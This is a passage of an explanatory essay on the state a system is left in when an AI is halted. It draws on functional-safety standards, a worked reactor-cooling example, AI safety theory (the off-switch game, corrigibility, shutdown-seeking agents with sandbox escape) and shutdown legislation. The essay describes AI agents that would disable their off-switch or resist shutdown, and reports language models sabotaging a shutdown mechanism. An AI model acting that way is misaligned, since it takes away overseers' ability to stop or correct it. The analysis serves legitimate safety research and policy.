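# Whether halting an AI-run system leaves a safe state

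## What a safe state is, and what can be stopped in an AI-run system

A halt is any deliberate stop of a machine, a program or a service. For many machines, it is the cautious choice. Anyone may press an escalator's red stop button, and doing so usually makes the riders safer. But a running chemical reactor relies on its controls to keep heat and pressure within bounds, so an operator who simply cuts the power can cause the release that the stop was meant to prevent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technology, treats the escalator as the simplest case and the process plant as one where an abrupt stop is itself a hazard.

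Even stopping an escalator carries some risk. An emergency stop is abrupt and can make people fall, so for ordinary halts engineers use a "glide stop", which brings the steps to rest over about a metre and a half. Washington's transit authority at first didn't advertise its stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. But failing to stop an escalator when it needs stopping does far more harm than stopping it needlessly. At Davis station, near Boston, riders walked past a man caught at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes in February 2026 before an employee stopped it, and he died ten days later. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone pressed the button within about two minutes. A bystander who has to weigh a possible fall against a possible strangling should press it. The risks are harder to weigh for a reactor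 operator, which is why trained staff shut plants down in a fixed order.

The question is pressing in late 2026 because several American proposals would require an AI "kill switch", a way to shut an AI system down quickly. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports that one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act, was still in committee in mid-September. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that some of the proposals would also let government officials order the shutdown. An official who gives that order needs to know what the system is running.

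### Safe for which hazard, and for how long

The term "safe state" comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with automatic protection. Its general standard is the International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508. The current edition dates from 2010, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the likely date of the next. IEC 61511 is the version for refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. It covers safety instrumented systems, which use sensors, logic and valves separate from the normal controls to bring a plant to a defined safe state.

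The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), a reprint of the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, defines a safe state as the "state of the process when safety is achieved", and safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". IEC 61508 applies the same idea to any equipment under control. The definition is nearly empty on its own. The useful content is in the notes and requirements around it, and mostly concerns the hazard and the time.

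A safety function, in the standard's terms, achieves or maintains a safe state "with respect to a specific hazardous event". Nobody can therefore judge whether a system is "safe when off" without naming the hazard, and designers have to write down a separate safe state for each function. They also have to look for states that are harmless one at a time but dangerous together. For example, venting one unit to the flare, the burner that disposes of waste gas, may be safe, while venting five at once may overload it. IADC Lexicon's *Safe State*, an entry in the drilling industry's glossary, repeats a warning from a 2013 ISO technical report that a state that is safe for one function can make a different hazardous event more likely. The report therefore recommends that designers consider the second hazard when they limit how often the first function may cause a mistaken trip (an automatic shutdown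 set off when a measured value crosses a threshold).

According to the notes in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a plant may pass through several intermediate safe states before the final one, and some safe states last only while something keeps controlling the process, whether briefly or indefinitely. Designers must specify how quickly the protective system has to reach the safe state. The process must then normally stay there until someone resets the system, so that a valve does not reopen merely because a reading has returned to normal.

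A stricter definition of a safe state is more useful for a system run by AI, because halting the AI may remove the continuous control it was supplying. Under this definition, a safe state is a condition in which the hazard is under control and stays so without further action for a stated time. A vessel kept cool by a pump with an eight-hour battery is in a safe state for eight hours, and somebody must have another arrangement ready before the battery runs out. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to bring certain systems to a halt "in a safe state", but, as Perez points out, it leaves open what counts as one.

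### Designing for failure, and three ways to stop a machine

Equipment is fail-safe if it can enter or remain in a safe state when something breaks, according to Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2017), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary. According to a note in an earlier entry, Electropedia's *fail-safe* (2015), the safe conditions need to be defined for each application. Designers usually make the system move to its safe state when it loses power or signal. For instance, a fuel valve may have a spring that closes it and an electric current that holds it open, so the fuel stops if the current fails. Perez describes this as the dominant practice in process plants, though the standard does not require it. Where losing power does not lead to a safe state, the Bureau of Indian Standards text requires designers to fit a backup supply, such as a battery, and a way to detect a broken circuit or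 a loss of power.

One proposal for AI works much like the spring-loaded valve. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working without it. If the hazard is the model's own computation, this design is fail-safe, because a cut line or a dead transmitter also stops the computation. But stopping a chip that regulates a boiler only removes the boiler's controller, which does not in itself make the boiler safe.

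The first edition of IEC 61508 did not use the concept of fail-safe. Its introduction, reprinted in CENELEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2001), explains that the concept may be of value where the ways of failing are well defined and complexity is fairly low, but the standard had to cover systems of every degree of complexity. Large AI models meet neither condition, because nobody can list in advance all the ways their outputs can go wrong. Fail-safe behaviour therefore has to come from the simpler parts around the model, such as a watchdog, which is a timer that a program must keep resetting. If the resets stop, the timer can cut power to the outputs.

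Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, have no safe way to stop at short notice. Designers make such systems fail-operational, which means they keep working after a fault. That takes duplicate equipment, backup power or a fallback (a simpler controller, a weaker model or human operators who take over the work). There can also be an option between full operation and a complete stop. Railway signalling engineers call it a "safe fall-back state", which Electropedia's *safe fall-back state* (2017) defines as a safe state with reduced functionality.

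Halts also differ in what happens to the power. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories.

| Stop category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately | A fan loses its supply and coasts to rest |
| 1 | The controls bring the machine to a stop, then power goes off | A drive brakes a heavy roller, then disconnects |
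| 2 | The controls bring the machine to a stop, and power stays on | A motor holds a raised load in position |

Category 0 is not always the quickest way to stop a machine. A heavy roller may take minutes to coast to rest after its power is cut, but only seconds to stop under powered braking. In the last row, electricity keeps the load off the floor. People who discuss AI kill switches mostly picture category 0. Speaking of local interventions, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall, "You literally unplug a cable." That may well be enough for a model that only answers questions.

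### The model, the program and the process

"Stopping the AI" can mean stopping the model, the program that runs it, or the process or service that the system operates. The model is the trained network that turns inputs into outputs, and by itself it does nothing else. Its output, in Perez's words, "becomes an action only through the program that runs it". If someone tells a model to send an email, the model produces a request, and the program that holds the email account sends the email. Perez concludes that because the program is ordinary software, ordinary measures will stop it whatever the model goes on to produce. These include revoking its passwords and keys, closing its account or cutting its connection. The process or service itself, such as water supply, traffic or payments, may keep going after the software stops.

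Different people usually control each of these. Feldgoise and colleagues sort possible kill switches by level, from chips and buildings through networks to software, and note that whoever can operate a switch may not be the technology's developer or owner. Reach also varies widely within a level. An operator can disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre, and broader actions disrupt more activity unrelated to the incident.

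The choice of what to stop matters a great deal, as a small example shows. Suppose an AI model sets the speed of a pump that circulates cooling water around a chemical reactor. Every few seconds, the model takes in the reactor's temperature and outputs a pump speed. A control program checks that speed and passes it to the motor drive, which supplies power to the pump. The last speed sent was 60 per cent of the maximum.

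If the model is halted, the program receives no new speeds. If the program holds the last order, the pump keeps turning at 60 per cent, which is fine as long as the vessel needs exactly that much cooling. But if the reaction speeds up, nothing raises the flow. If the code treats a missing figure as zero, the pump stops. A more careful programmer would have supplied a fallback, perhaps a simple thermostat rule that runs the pump faster as the vessel warms.

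If someone halts the program instead, the model may keep producing speeds, but they no longer reach the drive. Without a signal, the drive holds its last speed, goes to a preset speed, or stops, depending on a setting an engineer chose when installing it. It still carries out instructions it has already received. If the program had earlier loaded it with an instruction to slow down at six o'clock, the pump will slow down then. Perez describes the same problem in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks through software tools), where a halted agent leaves behind scheduled tasks and instructions already sent, and a clean stop has to close each of them.

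Halting the pump stops the cooling water, but the reaction keeps producing heat. Suppose it gives off 50 kilowatts and the contents take as much heat to warm as two tonnes of water. Warming two tonnes of water by one degree takes about 8,400 kilojoules, so at 50 kilojoules a second the temperature rises one degree roughly every 168 seconds. From 60 °C, it reaches a danger limit of 80 °C in 56 minutes. A real reaction usually speeds up as it warms, so the true margin is shorter. Halting the pump therefore leaves this vessel in a safe state for less than an hour. The model and the program are also still running. As the temperature rises, the model sets the pump speed to maximum, and when somebody restores power the pump may start immediately at full speed, forcing cold water around a hot vessel.

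If the same pump instead fills a tank on a roof, where the hazard is overflow, the better halt is the opposite one. Switching off the pump ends the danger at once and for good. If only the model is halted and its last order stays in force, the pump keeps running at 60 per cent until the tank overflows.

### When a halt is worth making

Stopping is worthwhile when it does less harm than carrying on. Four costs belong on the side of stopping:

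- **Transition risk** is the chance and size of harm while the system is coming to a stop, such as a fall on an escalator.
- **Residual hazard** is danger that remains after the stop: the heat in the vessel, or the timed order in the drive.
- **Outage harm** grows with the time that a stopped service is missing. In one of the scenarios in Perez, an AI agent diverts power from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent leaves the plants down, and their capacity comes back only over days.
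- **Restart risk** is the chance and size of harm in bringing the system back, as when the pump starts at full speed.

A halt is worth making if

*expected harm of carrying on > transition risk + residual hazard + outage harm + restart risk.*

"Expected" means that each possible harm is weighted by its probability, so a one-in-twenty chance of a $2 million release counts as $100,000. Suppose that is the expected harm of leaving the cooling pump under the control of a model whose speed settings have become erratic, for the four hours until an engineer can arrive. Switching off the pump might carry an even chance of the same release, since the vessel will overheat long before the engineer arrives. The residual hazard alone is then $1 million, which exceeds the $100,000 from leaving the model running, so this halt fails the test. Halting only the model and handing over to the thermostat rule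 might add $2,000 in transition risk, $10,000 in residual hazard in case the rule cannot cope, $3,000 in lost output and $2,000 in restart risk. The total is $17,000, so this halt passes easily. These figures are invented, but it is fairly common that stopping part of a system can be well justified when stopping all of it is clearly not.

If several halts pass, the one with the lowest total should be chosen, provided that it ends the danger. Feldgoise and colleagues similarly advise policymakers to look for the least disruptive mechanism that will halt the incident. Both sides of the comparison must cover the same period. Losing the water supply is a nuisance for ten minutes but an emergency for a week, so a halt that was right at noon may need to be reassessed by evening.

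The harms considered have to include everyone's, and a company's own assessment can leave some out. Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because shutting down disrupts a company's operations and weakens its competitive position. The company suffers all of those losses, while much of the harm from carrying on may fall on other people. An official with the power to order a shutdown may instead use it too readily, because the official would be blamed for a rogue system but would not bear the losses from an outage.

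The effects of stopping an AI system and of leaving it running are both hard to estimate, but the effects of stopping are easier to study beforehand. An engineer can work out the 56 minutes, check the drive's setting and rehearse the handover to the thermostat months before anyone needs to halt the model. When that time comes, people may not know what the system will do if left running, and Nitzberg warned that they might have to decide before they had all the information.

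## How AI safety theory treats being switched off

Comparing a halt with carrying on requires putting a value on the stopped state. AI safety theory, the largely mathematical study of how people could keep control of very capable machines, has usually assumed a value, because researchers were worried instead that such a machine would not let anyone stop it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this worry with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine built to pursue almost any goal achieves less of it once it is off, so disabling the switch is a useful step towards the goal.

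Theorists call a system that chooses actions an "agent", and use "utility" for a number that ranks outcomes from worse to better. An agent "prefers" an outcome if it chooses as though that outcome had higher utility, whether or not the agent has feelings.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, looked for a machine that would have a reason to leave its switch alone. Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's task is to maximise the human's utility, but it is unsure what that utility is. It has one action in view, worth *U* to her, and *U* may be positive or negative. The robot moves first and has three options:

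- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch. The result is worth *U*.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it proceed, for a result worth *U*, or switches it off, for a result worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, for a result worth 0.

Deferring to the human is useful because she knows something that the robot doesn't. If she is rational, she lets the action proceed when its value to her, *U*, is positive and presses the switch when *U* is negative. Deferring therefore keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with zero, so its value is the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never below the average of *U*. For a robot that believes *U* could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than acting at once or switching itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem in decision theory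 that free information never makes a rational chooser worse off.

The robot's incentive to let a human switch it off shrinks as it becomes more certain of *U*, the value of its action to her. If it is certain, and she sometimes makes mistakes, it does better by bypassing her. The advice to designers is therefore to build in an accurate amount of doubt, since a robot with too much is of little use.

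The paper sets the value of being off to zero "without loss of generality". This is mathematically correct, because adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change their ranking, so all payoffs can be measured from the off state. But it also makes *U* the amount by which acting is better than being off, with any harm from stopping already counted. The human therefore has to compare two outcomes, and the game assumes that she knows both. The zero can easily be misread as meaning that little happens when the robot stops, which is nearly true for a robot that fetches coffee.

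### When being off has a cost

Suppose instead that being off is worth −*c*, where *c* is the harm that stopping does to the human, perhaps because the robot is carrying a load that will fall. In an invented example, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −5 with probability 0.2, so acting at once is worth 8 − 1 = 7 on average. If stopping does no harm, deferring to the human is worth 8, because the human switches the robot off when the action would be worth −5, and being off is worth 0.

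If *c* is 8, a human who ignores the loss from stopping still presses the switch when she sees that the action would be worth −5, and gets −8 instead. Deferring to her is worth 8 − 1.6 = 6.4. A human who takes the loss into account lets the bad action go ahead, because −5 is better than −8, so deferring to her is worth 7.

| Average value to the human | Stop costs 0 | Stop costs 3 | Stop costs 8 |
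|---|---|---|---|
| Robot acts at once | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Robot defers, human ignores the cost | 8 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Robot defers, human counts the cost | 8 | 7.4 | 7 |

The two humans behave identically until the cost of stopping, *c*, exceeds 5, which is the harm of the bad action. Beyond that, the argument for deference holds only with the human who counts the cost. Deferring to her is worth the average of max(*U*, −*c*), which is never less than the value of acting at once. At *c* = 8 the two values are equal, because the switch is never worth pressing. With the other human, the robot loses 0.6 by deferring, because she doesn't know the cost and presses the switch even when stopping does more harm than the bad action. The robot's task is to maximise her utility, so it no longer has the incentive that was supposed to keep the switch available, and it has a reason to disable it.

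The person at the switch needs to know how much harm a stop would do at that moment, not just the average. Suppose that stopping is harmless nine times in ten and does 40 units of harm the tenth time. The average harm is 4, so if she knows only the average, she will stop every bad action, and deferring to her is worth 7.2. If she knows the current harm, she will stop a bad action only when stopping is harmless, which raises the value to 7.9. The robot may well have this information. In the game it announces only its intended action, but it could also announce what would happen if it stopped now.

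Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider humans who make mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. They trace the problem to the toddler's limited reasoning. In their model of human error, mistakes are random and become rapidly less likely as more is at stake. Overlooking the loss caused by a stop is a different sort of error, because the human in the example presses just as readily as before when that loss is 100, and ends up 95 worse off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of error, and found that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. That result should in principle cover a human who systematically overlooks *c*, but someone would still have to estimate how often she does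 so.

### Interruptions that impose a chosen behaviour

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes interruptions that can do more than switch a system off. The paper covers reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. Each interruption has a rule for when it may start, a probability that it takes effect, and an "interruption policy", the behaviour the agent follows until the interruption ends. The policy might make a robot step away from a cliff, or stop all motion at once. A designer can therefore choose a safe manoeuvre, much as a machine builder can choose a controlled stop instead of cutting the power.

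The theorems, however, concern what the agent learns from being interrupted. The paper's example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in. Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if this kind of bias fades with time. They prove that Q-learning, a standard method, already has this property, because it learns the value of the best available behaviour even while the agent is doing something else. Sarsa, a related method, needs a small change because it learns the value of what the agent does, including during interruptions. The proofs hold for any interruption policy, whether safe or disastrous.

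The theorems make two further assumptions that matter to anyone designing a stop. One is that pressing the button doesn't always work. Interrupting the agent every time in the same situation could prevent it from learning what happens afterward, so the theorems let the probability that a press works approach one only gradually. For the most general agent in the paper, that probability is 1 − 1/log(*t* + 1) at step *t*. With natural logarithms, about one press in seven would fail at step 1,000 and about one in fourteen at step 1,000,000.

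The agent also learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. This removes any motive to avoid interruption, but also any reason to prepare for it. A robot taking a heavy box down a ramp would ignore the chance of having to stop halfway. Orseau and Armstrong leave this problem to later work. They imagine an agent that people interrupt for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, and say it should arrange its tasks beforehand so that the pause does little harm. They think this "may require a completely different solution".

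### Making an agent indifferent to the button

In the off-switch game, the robot has a positive reason to leave the switch alone. An earlier approach was meant to make the agent indifferent to the switch. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) gives an agent one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down, which takes over when somebody presses a button. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent gains by blocking the button. If it is too high, the agent gains by getting someone to press the button, and might do something harmful to make that happen.

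One candidate solution adds a correction to the shutdown reward so that the agent expects the same total reward whether or not anyone presses the shutdown button. The agent therefore values being switched off as much as continuing to run, whatever state the shutdown leaves the world in.

Soares and colleagues show how the correction can fail, using an agent that is starting a construction project and will write the software for the heavy machinery. With invented numbers for illustration, careful software, which halts the machines safely when someone presses the button, has a normal utility of 100 and a shutdown utility of 0. Careless software saves a little time, so its normal utility is 101, but it leaves the machines running after a shutdown, so its shutdown utility is −1,000. The correction raises each shutdown utility to match the normal one, adding 100 for the careful software and 1,101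 for the careless. The agent therefore values the careful software at 100 and the careless at 101 whether or not someone presses the button, and writes the careless version. It would do so however small the saving and however bad the shutdown. A variant by Stuart Armstrong avoids this failure, but an agent built on it still acts as if it had false beliefs, and can take bad gambles as a result.

The correction also has an odd effect on when the agent is shut down. If the agent earns 10 when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, watching the coin is worth 5. But if the agent builds a small arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails, it values this plan at 10, because the button stays unpressed only on heads. The agent therefore has an incentive to get itself shut down whenever things go badly. If it were cooling a chemical reactor, that could well be when the reactor most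 needed a controller.

The paper also gives reasons to doubt that the shutdown utility would be easy to write down. A program on a single computer can save its state to disk and cut the power. But suppose the agent is halfway through constructing a building. If it drops control of its machinery at once, it may endanger people nearby. If it has to take down everything it has put up, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days. According to a footnote, "adequately defining safe shutdown behavior is a difficult problem in its own right".

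The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since asked how general the difficulty is. He assumes, among other things, that an agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C) and that it plans by reasoning backwards from the end. As *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates his theorem, an agent that prefers some prospect with the button unpressed to some prospect with it pressed will reliably prevent the pressing, and one with the opposite preference will reliably cause it. How good or bad it is to be off depends on the agent's own ranking. The paper adds that many agents plausibly think they can do more good while they are running. If stopping does harm, that belief is more likely to be true, so even a well-meaning agent has a motive to resist. Making the stop less harmful would not by itself prevent resistance, because on Thornley's assumptions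 a slight preference is enough.

### Plans that can be aborted

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, came closest to treating the state a system is left in after it stops as a research problem. *Shutdown problem* (Yudkowsky, 2016) separates defining "off" from building an agent that will accept being switched off. He proposes defining "off" as "Suspend safely to disk (and possibly safely abort plans in progress)", without leaving a hidden copy that continues the old work.

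The phrase in brackets covers most of the physical danger. In a companion entry, *low impact*, an AI paints a car pink using tiny self-replicating machines. Switching off the AI does nothing to the machines already made. The plan is "abortable" only if the AI has built a quiet self-destruct into every machine, so that the half-finished plan and the abort plan together have as little effect on the world as possible. The plan must be abortable at every moment from the start, which restricts the plans the AI may choose.

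The condition also makes sense for ordinary equipment. The cooled vessel from the previous section can absorb about 168 megajoules before it reaches its danger limit. An AI that tips in all the ingredients at once depends on the cooling pump until the reaction is over. It could instead feed one ingredient in slowly enough that the unreacted part could never release more than 168 megajoules. The batch would take longer, but the AI could abort at any time by closing the feed valve, and the vessel would stay below the limit even without the pump.

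Yudkowsky hoped for a more general protection, an agent that avoids all large side effects. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) attempts a formal definition of low impact, so that even an AI with a dangerous goal would not change the world much. One natural way to measure a plan's impact is to compare the world after the plan with the world if the AI did nothing. Doing nothing then has zero impact, for the same reason that being off was worth zero in the off-switch game. If the AI is already in charge of the vessel, this measure perversely assigns zero impact to letting it overheat and a large impact to keeping it cool.

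The entry describes a related difficulty with a nuclear plant. If people tell an AI to shut the plant down, they want it to favour preventing a release of radioactivity, not to accept whatever consequences are typical of a shutdown. The impact measure must therefore separate the effects people want from those they don't, and low impact was attractive because it seemed to avoid this judgement.

### Theories that put conditions on the stop

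Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, explicitly require a minimum value for the stopped state. Their agent must be obedient, meaning that it shuts down when told. It must keep the human vigilant, so that she asks for a shutdown whenever she would expect carrying on to be worse than stopping. It must also be "cautious", meaning that the expected utility of shutting it down is at least zero, where zero stands for an acceptable result. They prove that such an agent does no harm on average, because the human stops it whenever carrying on is worse than stopping, and caution ensures that the expected utility of stopping is at least zero.

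Carey and Everitt added the caution condition because an AI could otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. A vigilant human has no reason to switch off something she can't do without. Caution also guards against an overseer who overlooks the harm a shutdown would do. Carey and Everitt's definition of vigilance allows needless shutdown requests, so a human who presses the switch when shutdown is worth −8 still counts as vigilant, and only caution limits the damage she can do. The formula for caution averages over situations, although they describe a cautious agent as one that people can always shut down without loss. An agent therefore passes if its shutdown is worth +1 on 99 occasions out of 100 and −50 on the remaining one, since the average is 0.49. A plant operator would want to be able to shut the system down without loss at any moment.

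Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, put obedience to the stop command above every other consideration. Their motivation comes partly from experiments in which some leading language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, although such tests examine whether a stop works, not the state it leaves behind. Their scheme assumes that the values of the stop and the task are independent, so the utility of any outcome is the sum of one number for the shutdown setting and another for the task. For obedience always to take priority, its number must exceed any total the tasks could reach, and with enough tasks no finite number is large enough. They therefore rank outcomes as a dictionary orders words, first by obedience and then, only to break ties, by the value of the task.

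It is a strong assumption that the value of being switched off doesn't depend on the task. If stopping an AI does no harm while it answers questions but 8 units of harm while it cools a vessel, no single value for "off" fits both. The dictionary ranking also means that no harm from stopping, however great, can count against obeying. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that for this to be acceptable, the surrounding infrastructure must be able to "handle the resulting transition to a safe state". Their example is an aircraft's autopilot, which people can switch off because a qualified pilot is there to take over. Where no such person is available, the system needs a fail-safe state to go to.

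They say "we only need" to ensure this, but doing so requires a working fallback for every task the AI performs, ready at any moment. Without one, their hierarchy could break down, because they would place both "comply with shutdown" and "do not kill" at the top, and a stop that kills someone would make the two conflict. They also assume that a fallible human may misjudge the tasks but will understand the shutdown instruction, because it is simple. But the consequences of a shutdown may not be simple, and the human who ignored a cost of 8 misjudged them.

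Another family of proposals has the AI switch itself off. Goldstein and Robinson, in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), suggested building AIs whose only final goal is being shut down. Conitzer builds on this idea in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), where the AI's primary goal is to be off and useful work comes second. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are software enclosures that restrict what it can reach. The designers make the inner sandbox weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could escape it, and they put an off button just outside. An AI that became dangerously capable would then escape the inner sandbox and switch itself off before doing anything else.

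Conitzer points out that making the off state the best outcome the AI can reach is not enough. The AI might shut itself down "by blowing up the world", or first launch other AIs to make sure that it stays off. It has to stop "gracefully and quickly" and change little else, which requires a definition of low impact, still an unsolved problem.

The AI also determines when it shuts down. Conitzer imagines a system that fails to reach its shutdown button for years, while people come to depend on it, perhaps for their survival, until one day it succeeds. They could go back to an older model if losing the system did not cause harm too quickly. But if the AI succeeded because of a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, the older model might now be able to shut itself down too. He therefore recommends ways of shutting down that an AI either finds straight away or never finds.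 People restarting the system may also be tempted to make the button harder to reach and carry on, which would defeat the purpose of the valve.

### Leaving the stop to engineers

Theorists can reasonably say that what a stop leaves behind is outside their question. They study whether a machine will let people stop it, and they leave the design of the stop to engineers. Soares and colleagues say twice that they don't expect anyone to fit their button to a real machine, and that the shutdown problem is a toy model for studying incentives. A well-designed stop is also useless if the machine can evade it. Perez finds that engineering research has made progress "above all on the problem of resistance", though without a robust solution.

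This division of labour works where the surroundings determine how much harm a stop will do. An airline, for example, keeps a pilot on board whatever the autopilot does. It works less well where the harm depends on the AI's earlier choices. The construction agent writes the code that is supposed to halt the machinery, and the AI running the reactor decides how much unreacted chemical is in the vessel when someone presses the button. In such cases engineers have to limit what the AI can start as well as provide a way to stop it. For the reactor, they could fit a feed tank that holds no more than the vessel can safely absorb, and refill it only when the last charge has reacted. Closing the valve would then be safe whatever the AI had done before.

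## What AI shutdown laws and bills say about the state after a halt

If theorists leave the design of the stop to engineers, the law can settle who must do that work and what condition the stop must leave things in. Lawmakers have so far focused on ensuring that a switch exists. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that even basics such as who would use the switch, what it would shut off and when are unclear. The laws and bills contain even less about the condition of whatever the AI was running after a halt, the harm from stopping it, and its return to service.

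### The EU's undefined safe state

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in water, gas and electricity supply. The provider, the company that supplies the system, must ensure that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or some equivalent, and that it then comes to a halt "in a safe state".

The Act doesn't define "safe state," which has at least two readings. In the functional-safety standards, it means a state of the process being controlled. But Article 14 refers to the AI system coming to a halt, so a provider could take the phrase to mean that the software is at rest, with no instruction half sent. If the stop button for an AI that sets the speed of a reactor's cooling pump also stopped the pump, leaving the vessel 56 minutes from its danger limit, the button would satisfy the second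 reading but not the first.

The Act can defensibly leave "safe state" undefined, because nobody can name one safe state for every process. But IEC 61511 requires designers to name one for each safety function. The closest equivalents in the Act are its documentation rules. According to Perez, the provider must assess the oversight measures before selling the system and explain them in the instructions for use. Neither rule requires the provider to record what condition things are in after the stop button is used, or how long that condition lasts.

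The provider may also know the controller well but know very little about the vessel. The plant's owner knows the vessel. Article 26(5) requires the owner to suspend use of the system when the owner has reason to think there is a risk, but it doesn't repeat the wording about a safe state.

No public authority can press the stop button that Article 14 requires, but national authorities can order a provider to withdraw or recall a system. If the system breaks the rules, they set a deadline of at most fifteen working days. A plant could use that time to arrange a replacement, though the deadline exists for the provider's benefit. Perez points out that the provisions on risky systems never mention the Article 14 stop, so its condition about a safe state doesn't apply to them. The European Commission can also make a company restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, which could leave every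 product built on it without the model.

### Two American bills that count the cost of stopping

Only two of the proposals Perez examined take account of harm from the stop itself. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of training, the model and every derivative under their control. Developers would also have had to set out in advance the conditions for a shutdown and, when carrying one out, take into account the risk that it "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure".

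That clause required a developer to consider the harm a shutdown could cause when deciding whether to carry one out. But it didn't limit what the developer could do after considering that risk. It also covered only critical infrastructure, which might leave out a single chemical vessel. And a developer that sells access to its model over the internet may not know which of its customers has connected it to a waterworks.

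Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the second bill in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from selling access to an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. They would have to be able to do four things:

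- stop inference, which means running the trained model to produce outputs;
- end users' access;
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage. Other kinds don't have to harm anyone, such as a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down or pursuing a goal its operators didn't intend. The bill's examples of pursuing an unintended goal include a model disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, where a sudden stop may be most dangerous.

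The bill is unusual in providing for a fallback. When writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, the Secretary is to consider, among other measures, moving a dependent operation to "a backup system or an earlier version" of the technology. The Secretary must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

Both requirements apply to the rule-making, perhaps long before any emergency. The clause on emergency orders requires only that the action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The order must therefore fit the danger of letting the system run, but the clause doesn't explicitly require officials to weigh the danger of stopping it. An official could meet the test and still order a halt that did more harm than the incident. A sensible official would consider that harm anyway, and a court might read "proportionate" to include it.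 SB 1047 was clearer on this point because it tied the duty to the shutdown itself.

### After an emergency order

Once the Secretary issues an order, the company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) and its telemetry (the records of what it did). It must also notify users of the order and its likely effect on them, as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied, which officials then check by audit or inspection. Perez found no other proposal that requires a company to preserve weights and telemetry. Both help investigators, and the weights make it possible to restore the model. But nobody has to report the condition of anything the model was running, so the company could truthfully confirm that inference had stopped even if every pump that depended on it had also stopped.

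Notifying users could help a plant, but the bill sets no minimum warning before the halt. Suppose inference stops at noon, and the program that controls the cooling pump treats a missing speed as zero. An operator who reads the notice at 12:40 has sixteen minutes before the vessel reaches its danger limit. An hour's warning would avoid the problem, but it would also leave a possibly dangerous model running for another hour. That delay would be justified in some incidents and far too dangerous in others, and the bill gives the Secretary no guidance on how to choose.

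The plant's operator also has no duty under the bill to keep a fallback, because the duties fall on companies that sell access to large models, not on a chemical works that uses one. The rules might require the seller to keep an earlier version ready, which would help if only the newer version had the fault.

The bill contains no conditions for returning to service. A company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and no response counts as a refusal. An outage could therefore last a week before the company learned the result. It could last longer if the company then went to the federal appeals court in Washington, where it must file within 60 days of the order. These procedures let the company contest the order, but they don't determine who must check that a restart is safe or which customers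 to reconnect first. The order also has no expiry date, so it could remain in force after the danger has passed.

California's PAUSE Act of 2026, a much smaller proposal that didn't pass, did include a condition for resuming. It concerned companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend. If a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the operator would have had to silence the chatbot until a human moderator had reviewed the context and decided what to do. The operator would also have been barred from describing the pause to the user as a punishment. That rule addresses transition risk, because cutting off a distressed person can itself do harm. Perez objects that the moderator would have been an employee or agent of the operator, so the decision would have stayed inside the company.

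### Stopping rules in forty instruments

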